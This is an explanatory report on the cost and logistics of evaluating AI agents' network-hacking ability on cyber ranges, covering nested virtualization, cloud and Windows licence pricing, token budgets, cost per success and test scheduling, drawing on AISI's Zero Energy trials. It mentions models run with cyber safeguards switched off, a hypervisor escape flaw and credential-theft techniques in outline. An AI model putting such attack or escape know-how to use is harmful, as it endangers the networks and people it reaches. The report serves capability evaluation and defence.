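A slow network can make a model fail a trial it would otherwise have passed. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues stopped each MHBench run after 60 minutes. On a six-host network without a defender, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 captured its first flag after 29 minutes and all six within 30. If everything had taken twice as long, the model would have finished just before the limit, and if everything had taken slightly longer than that, it would have scored zero. A real slowdown would have a smaller effect, because a busy server does not slow the model itself.

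A token limit does not protect a trial from the effects of slow services. An agent whose command times out usually tries again or investigates the cause, and both use tokens that could have gone toward the attack. The agent may also abandon a correct approach because a service was too slow to answer, and the log would then look much like one from a model that chose badly.

Infrastructure faults can dominate a small set of results. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 ten times on Dante, a 15-machine practice network from the training company Hack The Box. Dropped connections and software faults ended eight of the runs early, each with at most one of the 27 flags, while the best run captured eight flags. The researchers do not attribute the faults to overcrowding, but an overloaded server can produce similar symptoms. An evaluator who counted all ten runs as valid would have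 greatly underestimated the model.

Evaluators can check for overcrowding by running a scripted attack on one copy alone and then on every copy at once. If the script fails or takes much longer on the full server, they should run fewer copies. The test should include the most demanding steps of the attack, such as port scans and password cracking, because ten busy networks can overload a server that has room for fifty idle ones.

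### Virtual machines inside virtual machines

Nested virtualization means running a hypervisor, with its own guests, inside a virtual machine, such as an ordinary cloud machine.

Modern processors let a guest execute most instructions directly. When the guest needs the hypervisor, as it does for certain kinds of access to a virtual device, the processor pauses the guest and switches to the hypervisor, which completes the operation and resumes the guest. The hardware supports only one level of this, so when a nested guest pauses, control first goes to the outer hypervisor, which has to pass the request to the inner one. The inner hypervisor can trigger more pauses while handling the request, so one operation may turn into many. Plain computation in a nested guest can still run at close to full speed, but disk and network traffic may be much slower.

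Nesting also makes memory harder to manage. The outer hypervisor treats the whole range as one large machine and cannot easily detect which inner guests are idle. The cloud machine's own operating system and hypervisor also use memory, which leaves less for the range.

Some hypervisors do not support nesting. A user on the forum for XCP-ng, an open-source hypervisor, wrote that XCP-ng did not yet support it but that its developers were committed to adding it.

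Nesting can also weaken the barrier between the agent and the server. KBY Technologies' *KVM CVE-2026-99312* (2026) describes a flaw in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, on servers with AMD processors. If nesting is switched on, a virtual machine that runs its own hypervisor can reach the host's memory. When the article appeared in November 2026, fixed kernels existed, but Debian's stable releases did not yet include the fix. Administrators could block the attack by changing one setting. The flaw matters more to evaluators than to most users because evaluators ask a capable attacker to take over their virtual machines.

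### The Windows protections missing from Zero Energy

Virtualization-based security (VBS) runs a small hypervisor underneath Windows and sets aside a region of memory that even the Windows kernel cannot read. One feature that relies on VBS, Credential Guard, keeps password hashes and Kerberos tickets in that region. Without Credential Guard, an attacker who becomes administrator on one workstation can often copy these credentials from memory and use them to log in to other machines, which is a standard way to move through a corporate network.

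On KVM, which Proxmox uses, a Windows guest with VBS runs its own hypervisor, so it needs nested virtualization even on a bare-metal server like the ones Ghanem described. If the range runs inside a cloud virtual machine, VBS adds a third level of virtualization.

According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), AISI turned off virtualization-based security (VBS), including Credential Guard, on Zero Energy, its hardest range, because VBS did not work well with nested virtualization. AISI had built the range to resemble a well-defended company, with endpoint protection, encrypted or signed internal traffic and a dedicated workstation for administrators. The range therefore lacked a defence that such a company would probably use.

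This made the range easier, but it is hard to tell by how much. The agent's goal was to recover the password hash of an administrator account in the research domain. A domain controller stores that hash in its database, which Credential Guard does not protect. Zorz also reports that a misconfigured router let the agent reach the domain controllers from its attack machine without first breaking into the external hosts. An agent that took this route may have had little need for credentials from a workstation's memory. The missing protection would probably matter much more on a range where the agent had to move from one workstation to the next.

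The gap between test networks and real ones could grow. TechSpot's *Microsoft will soon enable memory integrity by default on eligible Windows* (2026) reports that Microsoft planned to turn on memory integrity, another VBS feature, by default on eligible Windows 11 computers from October 2026. Memory integrity checks code before it can run in the Windows kernel, so it can block attacks that load a malicious driver. Evaluators who leave VBS off will be testing agents against computers less protected than Microsoft's default.

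Evaluators could instead run the few machines that need VBS on small physical computers connected to the virtual network. That would avoid nested virtualization, but each computer would hold only one host, each copy of the range would need its own set of computers, and evaluators could no longer reset those hosts with the hypervisor's snapshots.

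## What do cloud machines and software licences add to the bill?

At 2026 list prices, twelve trials of 15.4 hours on a network of 15 Windows virtual machines cost about $540 in cloud machines, Windows licences and disks, or $45 a trial. The same hours on a network of 15 Linux containers cost about $37 in total. Licences make up nearly half of the Windows bill. Both totals assume that the evaluator deletes the machines as soon as each trial ends. Machines left on between trials can easily cost more than the trials.

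### What a rented machine costs

Cloud providers price a machine by its memory and its virtual processors (vCPUs), each of which is usually half a physical core. In July 2026, a machine with two vCPUs and 8 GB of memory cost $0.097 an hour on demand, according to Google Cloud's *General-purpose machine type family*. AWS charges $0.101 for a similar one, according to CloudOptimo's *m7i.large vs m7i.16xlarge*, so the choice of provider makes little difference to the cost. Both bill by the second after the first minute.

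There is no bulk discount for larger machines. An AWS machine with 32 times the memory and processors costs exactly 32 times as much. Google's bare-metal server, with 192 vCPUs and 768 GB of memory, costs $9.68 an hour, the same price per vCPU as virtual machines of its type. But with bare metal, the evaluator has to rent the whole server, even for one small network.

Google takes 37 per cent off the price of the two-vCPU machine for a one-year commitment and 55 per cent for three years. The customer owes the fee every month, whether or not the machine is used, according to Google Cloud's *Virtual machines pricing*. A one-year commitment therefore saves money only if the machines run more than 63 per cent of the time, and a three-year commitment only if they run more than 45 per cent of the time. For a 15-machine network, the one-year fee is about $8,000, while renting the machines on demand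 for twelve trials costs $269.

A commitment also doesn't guarantee that a machine will be available. The customer needs a reservation for that, and Google and AWS both bill reservations at the normal rate even while the machines are off. Suppose an evaluator has five days with a new model and wants to be sure that twelve copies of the network can run at any moment. Reserving 180 of Google's two-vCPU machines for those five days costs about $2,100 before licences.

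Interruptible machines, which Google calls Spot VMs, are cheaper because the provider can take them back at any time. Google Cloud's *Spot VMs pricing* advertises discounts of up to 91 per cent, though prices can change daily. A newer two-vCPU machine with 7 GB of memory costs $0.058 an hour as a Spot VM, 40 per cent less than the on-demand machine above.

Spot machines suit short container tests much better than long intrusions on many machines. If each machine has a 1 per cent chance of being reclaimed during a trial, a network of 15 has a 14 per cent chance of losing at least one. In the bill worked out below, Spot machines would save about $9 a trial, but an interrupted trial also wastes its tokens, which cost about $85 in the example from The Decoder. If a broken trial costs as much as a finished one, the saving disappears once interruptions ruin more than about 7 per cent of trials.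 A container network that fits on one machine is much less likely to be interrupted, because it depends on only that machine.

### Which clouds allow nested virtualization

An evaluator who wants to run a hypervisor on rented hardware can use a bare-metal server or an ordinary cloud machine that allows nesting. Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud have offered nesting since 2017, but Amazon's AWS added it only on 16 February 2026, according to its *Document history for the Amazon EC2 User Guide*. Until then, AWS customers needed bare metal, and many developers rented Apple Mac servers because these were the smallest and cheapest bare-metal machines on offer (InfoQ, 2026).

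Nested virtualization costs nothing extra on AWS. AWS first offered it on three types of machine with recent Intel processors and has since added older Intel types, according to its *Use nested virtualization to run hypervisors in Amazon EC2 instances*. The only hypervisors AWS supports inside its machines are KVM, which Proxmox uses, and Microsoft's Hyper-V, so VMware's ESXi is not supported. AWS suggests bare metal for performance-sensitive work. Customers are responsible for securing the inner hypervisor, so an evaluator has to plan for an agent that escapes from a guest.

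The evaluator can also avoid nesting by renting each host in the network as a separate cloud machine. This helps with Windows ranges because AWS customers have been able to turn on Credential Guard, the protection missing from Zero Energy, on several ordinary machine types since June 2024. If they enable nesting on a Windows machine, AWS automatically switches off the feature that Credential Guard depends on.

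The disadvantage of separate cloud machines is that the network between them generally doesn't carry broadcast traffic, which some standard attacks on Windows networks need. For example, an attacker can answer a computer's broadcast request for a server's address and trick the computer into sending a password hash. Renting separate machines may therefore restore a missing defence but also rule out a realistic attack.

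### Storage, data transfer and idle machines

Disks add little to the bill while a trial runs. In Google Cloud's *Cost Estimate Summary* (2025), a 50 GB disk costs $5 a month, so the disks for 15 machines cost about 10 cents an hour. If evaluators keep a finished network for later models, those disks cost $75 a month, or $900 a year, which is more than the twelve trials cost. Snapshots usually cost less because they store only the blocks in use. For Google's cheapest type of snapshot, the customer pays for at least 90 days, even after deleting it sooner, according to N2WS's *Google Cloud Backup Pricing* (2026).

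Data transfer adds little to the bill during a trial, because most of what leaves the cloud is text sent to the model and the logs. A hundred million tokens come to less than a gigabyte. Moving the network to another provider costs more. Google charges $0.12 a gigabyte for the first terabyte, after a free 100 GB a month, according to VPSBenchmarks' *Google Compute Engine Hyperscaler*. Copying out fifteen full 50 GB disks would cost about $78.

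Leaving machines on between trials can cost more than the trials themselves. A Windows network of 15 machines costs $2.94 an hour, including licences and disks, whether or not a trial is running. Leaving twelve copies of the network on for the 60 hours from Friday evening to Monday morning costs about $2,100, nearly four times the cost of the trials. Stopping the machines ends the charge for processors and memory, but the charge for disks continues until they are deleted.

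### What Windows costs

The simplest way to license Windows in a cloud is to rent a machine with the licence included in the price. Google's estimate and AWS's *Amazon EC2 On-Demand Pricing* both list Windows Server at $0.046 per vCPU-hour. In Google's estimate, the Windows licence for a four-vCPU machine costs $134.32 a month, more than the $97.84 for the machine itself.

The licence fee depends on processors, not memory, but hosts in a range mostly need memory. AWS lets customers switch off some of a machine's vCPUs and pay for fewer licences. A range full of idle file servers and workstations could probably run on half its vCPUs, unless the agent has to crack passwords on those hosts.

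Database servers cost more to license. AWS charges $0.166 per vCPU-hour for Windows with the Standard edition of SQL Server, Microsoft's database, and $0.421 with the Enterprise edition. Licences for one database server with four vCPUs and the Enterprise edition cost $1.68 an hour, more than plain Windows Server licences for all 15 machines. Microsoft also has a free Developer edition for development and testing, so an evaluator should check whether its terms cover the range before renting a paid edition.

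Some providers charge for licences by the month. Catalyst Cloud's *Bundled OS Licenses for Compute* (2025) sets the price at NZ$13 for every two vCPUs, with a minimum of one calendar month. Licences for one copy of the network would cost NZ$195, and an evaluator could run all twelve trials on that copy, one after another. Licences for twelve copies running side by side for a single night would cost NZ$2,340. The fee also applies to images cloned from a licensed server, so the usual method of cloning a finished snapshot does not avoid it.

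Microsoft licenses Windows Server by physical core on hardware the evaluator owns. The evaluator must license every core in the server, and at least 16, even if the Windows guests use only a few. The Standard edition then covers two virtual machines, and the evaluator must license all the cores again for every two more. The Datacenter edition costs several times as much but covers any number. Six copies of a 15-machine network make 90 virtual machines, so Datacenter is the only sensible choice. Users or devices that connect to the servers may also need client access licences, and Microsoft sells desktop Windows on separate terms. Clouds mostly avoid those desktop terms by renting out Windows Server instead. For example, the machine in Google's estimate is labelled "Virtual Windows Workstation" but runs a server edition.

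Cloud providers let organisations use Windows licences they already own mainly on hardware reserved for a single customer. Google Cloud's *Compute Engine* lists this option for sole-tenant nodes, and *Amazon EC2 Dedicated Hosts On-Demand(OD) Instances*, a price list for AWS's Chinese regions, lists it for Dedicated Hosts, subject to Microsoft's terms. Microsoft tightened those terms in October 2019, and Windows Server licences bought since then generally don't cover dedicated hardware at Amazon or Google.

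Practice networks, including Game of Active Directory, usually run free evaluation editions of Windows. The Server edition lasts 180 days and the desktop edition lasts 90. After that, the machine shuts down every hour, which would ruin a 15.4-hour trial. The expiry date also limits how long evaluators can reuse a saved network. Microsoft provides these editions for people to try out Windows, so an organisation that publishes official results from tests run on them should ask Microsoft or a lawyer whether the licence allows this.

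### Hypervisors and security products

Proxmox is free to use, as is KVM on its own, though Proxmox's maker sells optional support priced per processor socket. VMware used to be a common choice for cyber ranges, but Broadcom bought it in 2023 and soon stopped selling permanent licences, replacing them with subscriptions priced per core. Buyers often negotiate the price, but even at an assumed $100 per core a year, a 64-core server would cost $6,400 a year to license.

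Endpoint protection is security software that runs on each machine, watches for signs of an attack and may block it. Windows includes a basic antivirus program, Microsoft Defender, at no extra charge. Companies often add a commercial product that reports to a central console, which vendors usually charge for per device per year. At an assumed $100 per device, protecting one copy of the network costs $1,500 a year. If the vendor counts every clone, protecting six copies costs $9,000. An evaluator should agree with the vendor on how to count machines that exist for less than a day.

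These products can also be awkward to use in a range for reasons other than price. Many need a connection to the vendor's cloud, which evaluators may not want to allow from a network that an AI agent is attacking. Some licences restrict the publication of test results. A vendor that wants to know how its product fares against such agents may waive both the fee and the restriction, but the evaluator would then depend on the vendor's goodwill.

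### The bill for twelve trials

Twelve trials of 15.4 hours make 184.8 range-hours. The bill uses these inputs:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Windows host: 2 vCPUs, 8 GB | $0.097118 an hour | Google Cloud |
| Windows Server licence | $0.046 per vCPU-hour | AWS, Google Cloud |
| Disk: 50 GB per Windows host | $5 a month | Google Cloud |
| Bare-metal server: 192 vCPUs, 768 GB | $9.677184 an hour | Google Cloud |
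| Large virtual machine: 96 vCPUs, 768 GB | $6.288672 an hour | Google Cloud |
| Small Linux machine: 4 vCPUs, 16 GB | $0.194236 an hour | Google Cloud |
| Owned server: 64 cores, 768 GB | $30,000 | Assumed |
| Power, space and repairs | $4,000 a year | Assumed |
| Windows Datacenter for 64 cores | $28,000 | Assumed |
| Share of three years in which the owned server runs trials | 25 per cent | Assumed |

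With separate cloud machines, each trial uses 15 of its own. A network costs $1.46 an hour for the machines, $1.38 for Windows and $0.10 for disks, so 184.8 hours cost $543. The price is the same whether the trials run together or one after another.

A server with 768 GB of memory has about 690 GB for the guests after 10 per cent is held in reserve. That is room for seven copies of the network at 90 GB each, but six are enough to finish twelve trials in two batches. The two batches take 30.8 hours, and renting the server for that time costs $298. The Windows licences are harder to price because the rate for a rented machine normally covers that machine's own operating system, and the evaluator has to ask the provider whether it also covers the guests. If the same rate applies to every vCPU in the server, which matches Microsoft's practice of licensing whole servers, the licences add $272.

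The large virtual machine, with nesting, has the same memory and half the vCPUs. It could run the same two batches for less money if its processors can handle six networks and the evaluator accepts the drawbacks of nesting.

The owned server costs $70,000 over three years, including $12,000 for power, space and repairs. If it runs trials for a quarter of that time, each hour of use costs $10.65, and the two batches cost $328.

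For the Linux network, each trial gets one small machine that holds all 15 containers at half a gigabyte each, plus a single 50 GB disk. The full comparison is:

| Arrangement | Machines | Windows | Disks | Total | Per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 separate Windows machines | $269 | $255 | $19 | $543 | $45 |
| Rented bare-metal server | $298 | $272 | $19 | $589 | $49 |
| Rented large virtual machine with nesting | $194 | $136 | $19 | $349 | $29 |
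| Owned server | $197 | $131 | in server price | $328 | $27 |
| 15 Linux containers | $36 | none | $1 | $37 | $3 |

The totals exclude an attack machine, which would add about $18 for twelve trials at the on-demand price of a two-vCPU machine. They also exclude startup time, commercial security software, staff time and tokens.

The Windows network costs about 15 times as much as the containers. Licences account for $255 of the $506 difference, and larger machines account for $233. Packing the containers more tightly would widen the gap. All twelve copies need about 90 GB of memory, so they could share one machine with 128 GB and 16 vCPUs. Running that machine for 15.4 hours costs $16.

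### What moves the total most

The bill depends most on how much of the paid time is spent running trials. On the bare-metal server, running one network at a time instead of six raises the cost from $589 to about $3,440, because the evaluator then rents the whole server for 184.8 hours. Each hour spent installing a hypervisor or copying images onto the server also adds $18.51 at the assumed licence rate.

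The cost per trial on the owned server depends even more on how much the server is used. The twelve trials cost $82 in total if it is in use all the time for three years, $328 if it is in use a quarter of the time and about $1,640 if it is in use 5 per cent of the time. An evaluator who bought it for these trials alone would pay the full $70,000. The owned server becomes cheaper than the rented bare-metal one at about 14 per cent use, or some 3,800 hours in three years.

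The Windows licence is the only price that makes a large difference to the cost of the separate machines. Without it, the total falls from $543 to $288. With the licence, spot machines would lower the total to $435 if nothing interrupted them, and doubling the size of every disk would add only $19.

The assumed prices for the owned server are uncertain, particularly for memory, and an evaluator should replace them with quotes. The cost of staff time could exceed all of them. If maintaining the server takes a tenth of the time of an engineer who costs $100,000 a year, that adds $30,000 over three years.

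### Universities, state institutes and AI developers

Renting is cheaper for a university group that wants twelve trials. At $45 a trial, the group would have to run about 515 trials a year for the $70,000 server to pay for itself, or about 310 if the university already had a suitable Windows Server licence. Cloud cost becomes a serious barrier when the group wants to train agents rather than test them. Qin and colleagues consider even a few hundred desktop environments expensive for academic research. They estimate that running 128 of them costs about $300 a day on separate servers and about $30 a day on two shared ones.

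Qin and colleagues' cheapest server, an older model, costs about $1.23 an hour, a fifth of the price of Google's large virtual machine with the same memory. At that rate, the two batches of Windows trials would cost $38 in server time. But such servers may carry a setup fee. A commenter in the forum discussion *AWS Adds support for nested virtualization* mentions fees of up to €350 at the German provider Hetzner, which would cancel most of the saving on a single set of trials. The university would also have to arrange its own Windows licences.

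A state institute is more likely to test often enough to justify its own servers, and may want them for security anyway. It can also mix rented and owned machines, both of which UK AISI's plug-ins support. But its demand comes in bursts. If developers give it a few days with each new model, it needs enough capacity for those days, and the servers may sit mostly idle in between. A server used five days a month is busy about 16 per cent of the time, barely above the point at which owning costs less than renting bare metal. Renting extra machines for the busy days would help, but only if the institute is willing to run its most sensitive tests in a commercial cloud.

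A large AI developer can test versions of its models throughout training, which keeps servers busy enough to justify long commitments. It probably also pays less than list price. At 1,000 trials a year, running the Windows network on separate cloud machines would cost about $45,000 at list price, and the owned server could do the same work with less than a third of its capacity. Either option would cost little for a company of that size, and settling the licence terms may take more effort than funding the trials.

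## Which runs out first: money for tokens, machines or time?

A typical attack by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's Zero Energy range used $168 of tokens and took 15.4 hours. Renting 15 Windows machines for that long would cost about $45, just over a quarter of the token cost. But twelve such runs would take almost eight days one after another, and AISI tested the model over only four days.

### The Zero Energy test

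Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The network has three Active Directory forests: corporate, management, and research and development. A forest is a group of domains that share a configuration and trust each other. Forests don't trust each other by default, so an attacker who controls one still has to find a way into the next.

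Each run started on a Kali Linux machine with network access but no domain account. AISI told the agent which administrator's password hash to recover, but not how. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that AISI had planted no route, so an agent could spend hours on an approach that had no chance of working.

Zorz gives the median times and costs:

| Model | Result | Median time | Median token cost |
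|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved all 11 finished runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every run | none | none |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Both Astra models did original research during the attack, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. They formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools.

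AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which normally make them refuse or limit help with hacking. The range had automatic endpoint protection but no people or AI responding to alerts, and some Windows protections were off. Its software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards.

The router error also affects the run times, because it let agents skip the external hosts by disguising their connections as traffic from inside the network. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI treats the runs as if the attacker already had a foothold, and plans to test outside and inside starts separately in the next version. Breaking in from outside would probably take longer, so an evaluator planning trials on the corrected range should allow more time than these medians.

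GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret. AISI noted that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the AI security testing company Irregular, gives GPT-5.6 Sol a 94 per cent success rate on shorter simulated network attacks and GPT-6 Astra 100 per cent. Those tasks alone would have shown only a small difference between two models that got opposite results on Zero Energy. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, so its perfect record on Zero Energy may not carry over to other well-defended networks.

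### What the model costs beside the network

GPT-6.2 Astra used about $11 of tokens an hour on Zero Energy, and GPT-6 Astra about $10. The 15-machine Windows network, used here as a stand-in for Zero Energy, costs $2.94 an hour to rent. Zero Energy may be larger or smaller.

Shorter attacks cost much less in tokens. *StealthBench* (2026), which measures how well AI attackers avoid leaving traces, reports spending $345.42 on 771 runs, or about 45 cents a run, including the AI judges that scored them. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026), a full attack on Game of Active Directory cost about $28.50 and took over four of its five hosts. The table shows how long the network would have to run to cost as much as the tokens. It assumes 20 cents an hour for a small Linux machine full of containers, and nearly the same for each Windows machine.

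| Trial | Tokens | Network, per hour | Hours until the costs are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| StealthBench, one short run | $0.45 | $0.20 | 2 |
| Game of Active Directory, five hosts | $28.50 | $0.98 | 29 |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra | $168 | $2.94 | 57 |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra | $429 | $2.94 | 146 |

The Zero Energy runs finished in less than a third of the time needed for the costs to become equal. If an evaluator could replace the Windows network with containers, a run with GPT-6.2 Astra would cost a fifth less, $171 instead of $213. A $2,600 budget would then cover 15 runs instead of 12.

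The comparison changes with a cheap model. AISI spent $1.19 on a 100-million-token run with DeepSeek V4-Pro, less than the Windows network costs in half an hour. The network would then account for nearly the whole bill, and using containers instead would cut that bill by more than 90 per cent. Network size affects the comparison less, because a range would need about 55 Windows machines to cost as much per hour as GPT-6.2 Astra.

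The software around the model also affects the token bill. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) tested two versions of ARTEMIS, an agent system that starts extra agents to investigate promising leads. One version cost $18.21 an hour and the other $59, yet they found similar numbers of vulnerabilities. At $59 an hour, a 15.4-hour run costs about $900, and the price of the network adds little to the total.

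Published costs often leave out the network. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which compares agents on both attack and defence, counts tokens and paid lookups but excludes its Kubernetes cluster, storage, monitoring infrastructure and the time analysts spent reviewing results. This is reasonable for estimating an attacker's costs, because the victim pays for the network, but an evaluator has to pay for the network as well as the tokens and lookups.

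### How large a token budget should be

Token caps keep tests affordable, but a low cap can make a capable model look weak. AISI and Irregular tested this on subsets of their private hacking tasks, using models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular 1,000 turns. A model can only consider a limited amount of text at once, so AISI's setup condensed earlier work to help the agent keep track of it, and Irregular did something similar.

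Newer models made better use of extra tokens. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, they benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8 per cent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability.

Each run was fairly cheap. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. Irregular's runs averaged less than $1 on easier tasks and up to $20 on medium and most hard ones, though a few hard tasks came close to $100. The total cost is high because evaluators need many tasks and several runs of each.

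AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent with 50 million, which is about 5.4 points for each of roughly 4.6 doublings. At that rate, going from 50 million to 100 million tokens would add about 5 points and could nearly double the cost of the failed runs.

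The samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to measure success rates precisely. AISI also could not separate the models' contribution from that of the surrounding software. A higher token cap may make little difference on tasks that are already easy for a model. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all the longest tasks in AISI's narrow suite with a cap of only 2.5 million tokens.

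Raising the token cap also keeps the network occupied for longer. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used about 79,000 tokens a minute. At that rate, 2.5 million tokens last about half an hour and 50 million last about 10.5 hours. An evaluator who raises the cap may need more copies of the network to finish in the same time.

### Cost per success

A low success rate can still mean that an attack is affordable. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes measuring this with the expected cost per success:

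**cost per success = total cost of all runs ÷ number of successful runs**

Many criminals could afford to run a leading model repeatedly until it succeeded on either of two Irregular tasks. The first task involved a misused cryptographic scheme. The model succeeded in 1.7 per cent of runs, at an average cost of $3.81 a run, or $224 per success. The second task required the model to exploit a known vulnerability and move between machines. It succeeded in 4.16 per cent of runs, at $40.18 a run, or $965 per success.

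A single result can change these estimates a lot. One success in 24 runs would give a rate of 4.16 per cent, and a second success would have roughly halved the $965 estimate.

Failed runs make up most of the cost because they usually continue until they reach the cap. Successful runs on the $965 task cost $7.15 on average, so the failures must have cost about $42 each. *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026), a comparison of coding agents on hacking tasks, found a similar pattern. With GPT-5, a solved task cost $0.15 and a failed one $0.51. With GPT-5.5, the figures were $0.44 and $3.47.

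Cost per success typically falls and then rises as the token cap increases. With a very low cap, almost every run stops before the model can finish. A higher cap lets more runs succeed, so each success is cheaper. Eventually, most of the extra tokens go to runs where the model is stuck or has made a fatal mistake, and cost per success rises again. AISI and Irregular found this pattern on their difficult tasks.

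AISI's example, in which 5 per cent of runs succeed at 2 million tokens and 30 per cent at 50 million, can show where the dip falls. Suppose tokens cost $1 per million and every run uses its whole budget, which overstates the cost of successful runs. The last column adds $5 per run for resetting the network and checking the log.

| Token cap | Success rate | Cost per success, tokens only | With $5 added per run |
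|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 2.8% | $54 | $235 |
| 3 million | 8.1% | $37 | $98 |
| 6 million | 13.5% | $44 | $81 |
| 50 million | 30% | $167 | $183 |

The fixed cost moves the dip from about 3 million tokens to about 6 million. An evaluator whose network makes each run expensive to start should therefore let runs continue longer.

AISI suggests using the dip to choose a budget without overspending. That works for estimating the lowest cost of a success, but it can badly underestimate what a model can do. In this example, success is cheapest at a cap where the model fails more than nine times in ten, although it would succeed in nearly a third of runs with 50 million tokens. An evaluator who wants to know the model's limits should set the cap well above the dip.

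Cost per success is most useful for attackers who can try many targets and lose little when they fail. It is less informative about an attack on one well-guarded organisation, where a failed attempt may alert the defenders and lead them to block the route. Token prices change, so Irregular recommends either reporting token counts alongside dollars or repeating the tests regularly. If a model never succeeds, as with GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy, cost per success cannot be calculated. Irregular advises evaluators to report how much they spent before stopping, because failure after $10,000 of tokens is much stronger evidence than failure after $2.

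### Turning run length into a queue

Evaluators who get a model shortly before its release have to fit their trials into a fixed window. Each copy of the network can finish only a whole number of runs in that time:

**runs per copy = window ÷ (run time + reset time), rounded down**

**copies needed = number of runs ÷ runs per copy, rounded up**

Twelve runs of 15.4 hours take about 185 range-hours, or 7.7 days on one copy. In a four-day window, one copy has time for six runs, so the evaluator needs two copies. Twelve runs of 42.6 hours take about 511 range-hours, or 21 days on one copy. Each copy can finish only two in four days, so the evaluator needs six. Other windows give these numbers, leaving out reset time:

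| Window | Copies for twelve 15.4-hour runs | Copies for twelve 42.6-hour runs |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 2 | 4 |
| 4 days | 2 | 6 |
| 2 days | 4 | 12 |
| 1 day | 12 | impossible |

These results are approximate because they assume every run takes the median time. A few very slow runs can push the average well above the median. With two copies and a four-day window, the runs fit only if they average 16 hours or less, which is 36 minutes more than the median. Half-hour resets between runs would use up most of that margin. Three copies would allow an average of 24 hours, so a careful evaluator would prepare at least three.

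Constantin reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, which is at most 96 hours. Run one after another, the twelve runs would have needed about 134 hours, even if the five fastest had all matched the record of 5 hours 18 minutes and none of the slower half had taken longer than the median. AISI must therefore have run more than one copy of Zero Energy at a time.

The evaluator also has to choose the number of copies before knowing how good the model is. A weak model may use more range time than a strong one because its runs continue until they reach the cap. At GPT-6.2 Astra's pace, a run that uses 100 million tokens lasts 21 hours. Twelve failed runs of that length would need three copies to finish within four days.

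### Rate limits

Companies that provide AI models usually limit how many requests and tokens a customer can use each minute. If an evaluator exceeds the limit, the service rejects further requests for a while, and the agent waits while its network keeps running.

Twelve simultaneous runs like GPT-6.2 Astra's median one would use 877 million tokens in total, at about 950,000 a minute (79,000 each). If the limit were 400,000 a minute, they would take at least 36.5 hours instead of 15.4, and the machines for each run would cost $107 instead of $45. Under that limit, six copies used twice each could finish the runs in about the same time for half the machine cost. If the limit were below about 152,000 tokens a minute, the twelve runs could not finish in four days on any number of copies.

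This calculation may overstate the problem. An agent resends much of its earlier text at every turn, and some providers do not count text they have stored from a previous request towards the limit. Demand also varies, since an agent uses few tokens while it waits for a long scan to finish. An evaluator can measure demand by running a few trials at the same time before the test begins, and then ask the developer for a high enough limit.

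Rate limits can also distort the results. If a trial has a limit on elapsed time, an agent that spends half of it waiting for the model has less time to attack and may fail because of the evaluator's quota. Limiting only working time, which excludes these waits, avoids this problem, but the trials may then take more days than the evaluator has.

### When each limit matters most

With short tasks in containers, money for tokens usually runs out first. Running 100 tasks five times each at AISI's average of $10 a run costs $5,000 in tokens. If each run takes two hours on a small Linux machine, the machines cost only $200. Adding machines is easy, but the limit on tokens per minute may prevent the evaluator from using them. A server with room for 61 container networks could need almost 5 million tokens a minute at GPT-6.2 Astra's pace.

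An evaluator can save tokens by running fewer repeats of tasks whose results are already clear. AISI's open-source tool optstop continues repeats where uncertainty is high and stops them where the estimate is precise or stable enough. Cutting repeats this way saves more money than making the containers cheaper.

In long intrusions on virtual machines, tokens are still the largest expense, but memory limits how many runs can proceed at once. Twelve median runs with GPT-6 Astra cost about $5,100 in tokens and $1,500 in rented Windows machines. If the evaluator owns one server that holds six copies of the network, the runs take 85 hours in two batches. Renting more servers, rather than spending more on tokens, would shorten that time. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* also offers to host many copies of a range at once, so an institute can buy the capacity without managing it.

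Before a release, time can run out even if the evaluator has plenty of money and machines. More copies allow more runs but do not shorten each run. In a four-day window, a 42.6-hour run has to start within the first 53 hours to finish, and a model that needs five days for an attack cannot finish one.

Automated trials also compete with other work for those days. Ghanem wanted AISI to leave time for experts to explore each new model by hand, since a specialist may think of something that no existing test covers. This work uses the same access period as the trials, and possibly the same token quota. Running the trials on more copies at once leaves the experts more of the week to explore the model and follow up surprising results.

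Waiting for the public release does not fully solve the problem. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the version AISI tested, and Thesis9 reports that only approved security users can get a version that refuses less. An evaluator without that access would measure the safeguards as well as the model's ability to break into a network.

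## How many trials have evaluators run, and on how large a network?

AISI usually gives each model ten attempts at The Last Ones, a network of about 20 hosts. Container benchmarks report hundreds or thousands of runs, but most run each task only one to five times per model. Evaluators have used containers to test far more networks, but not to repeat trials on the same network more often.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

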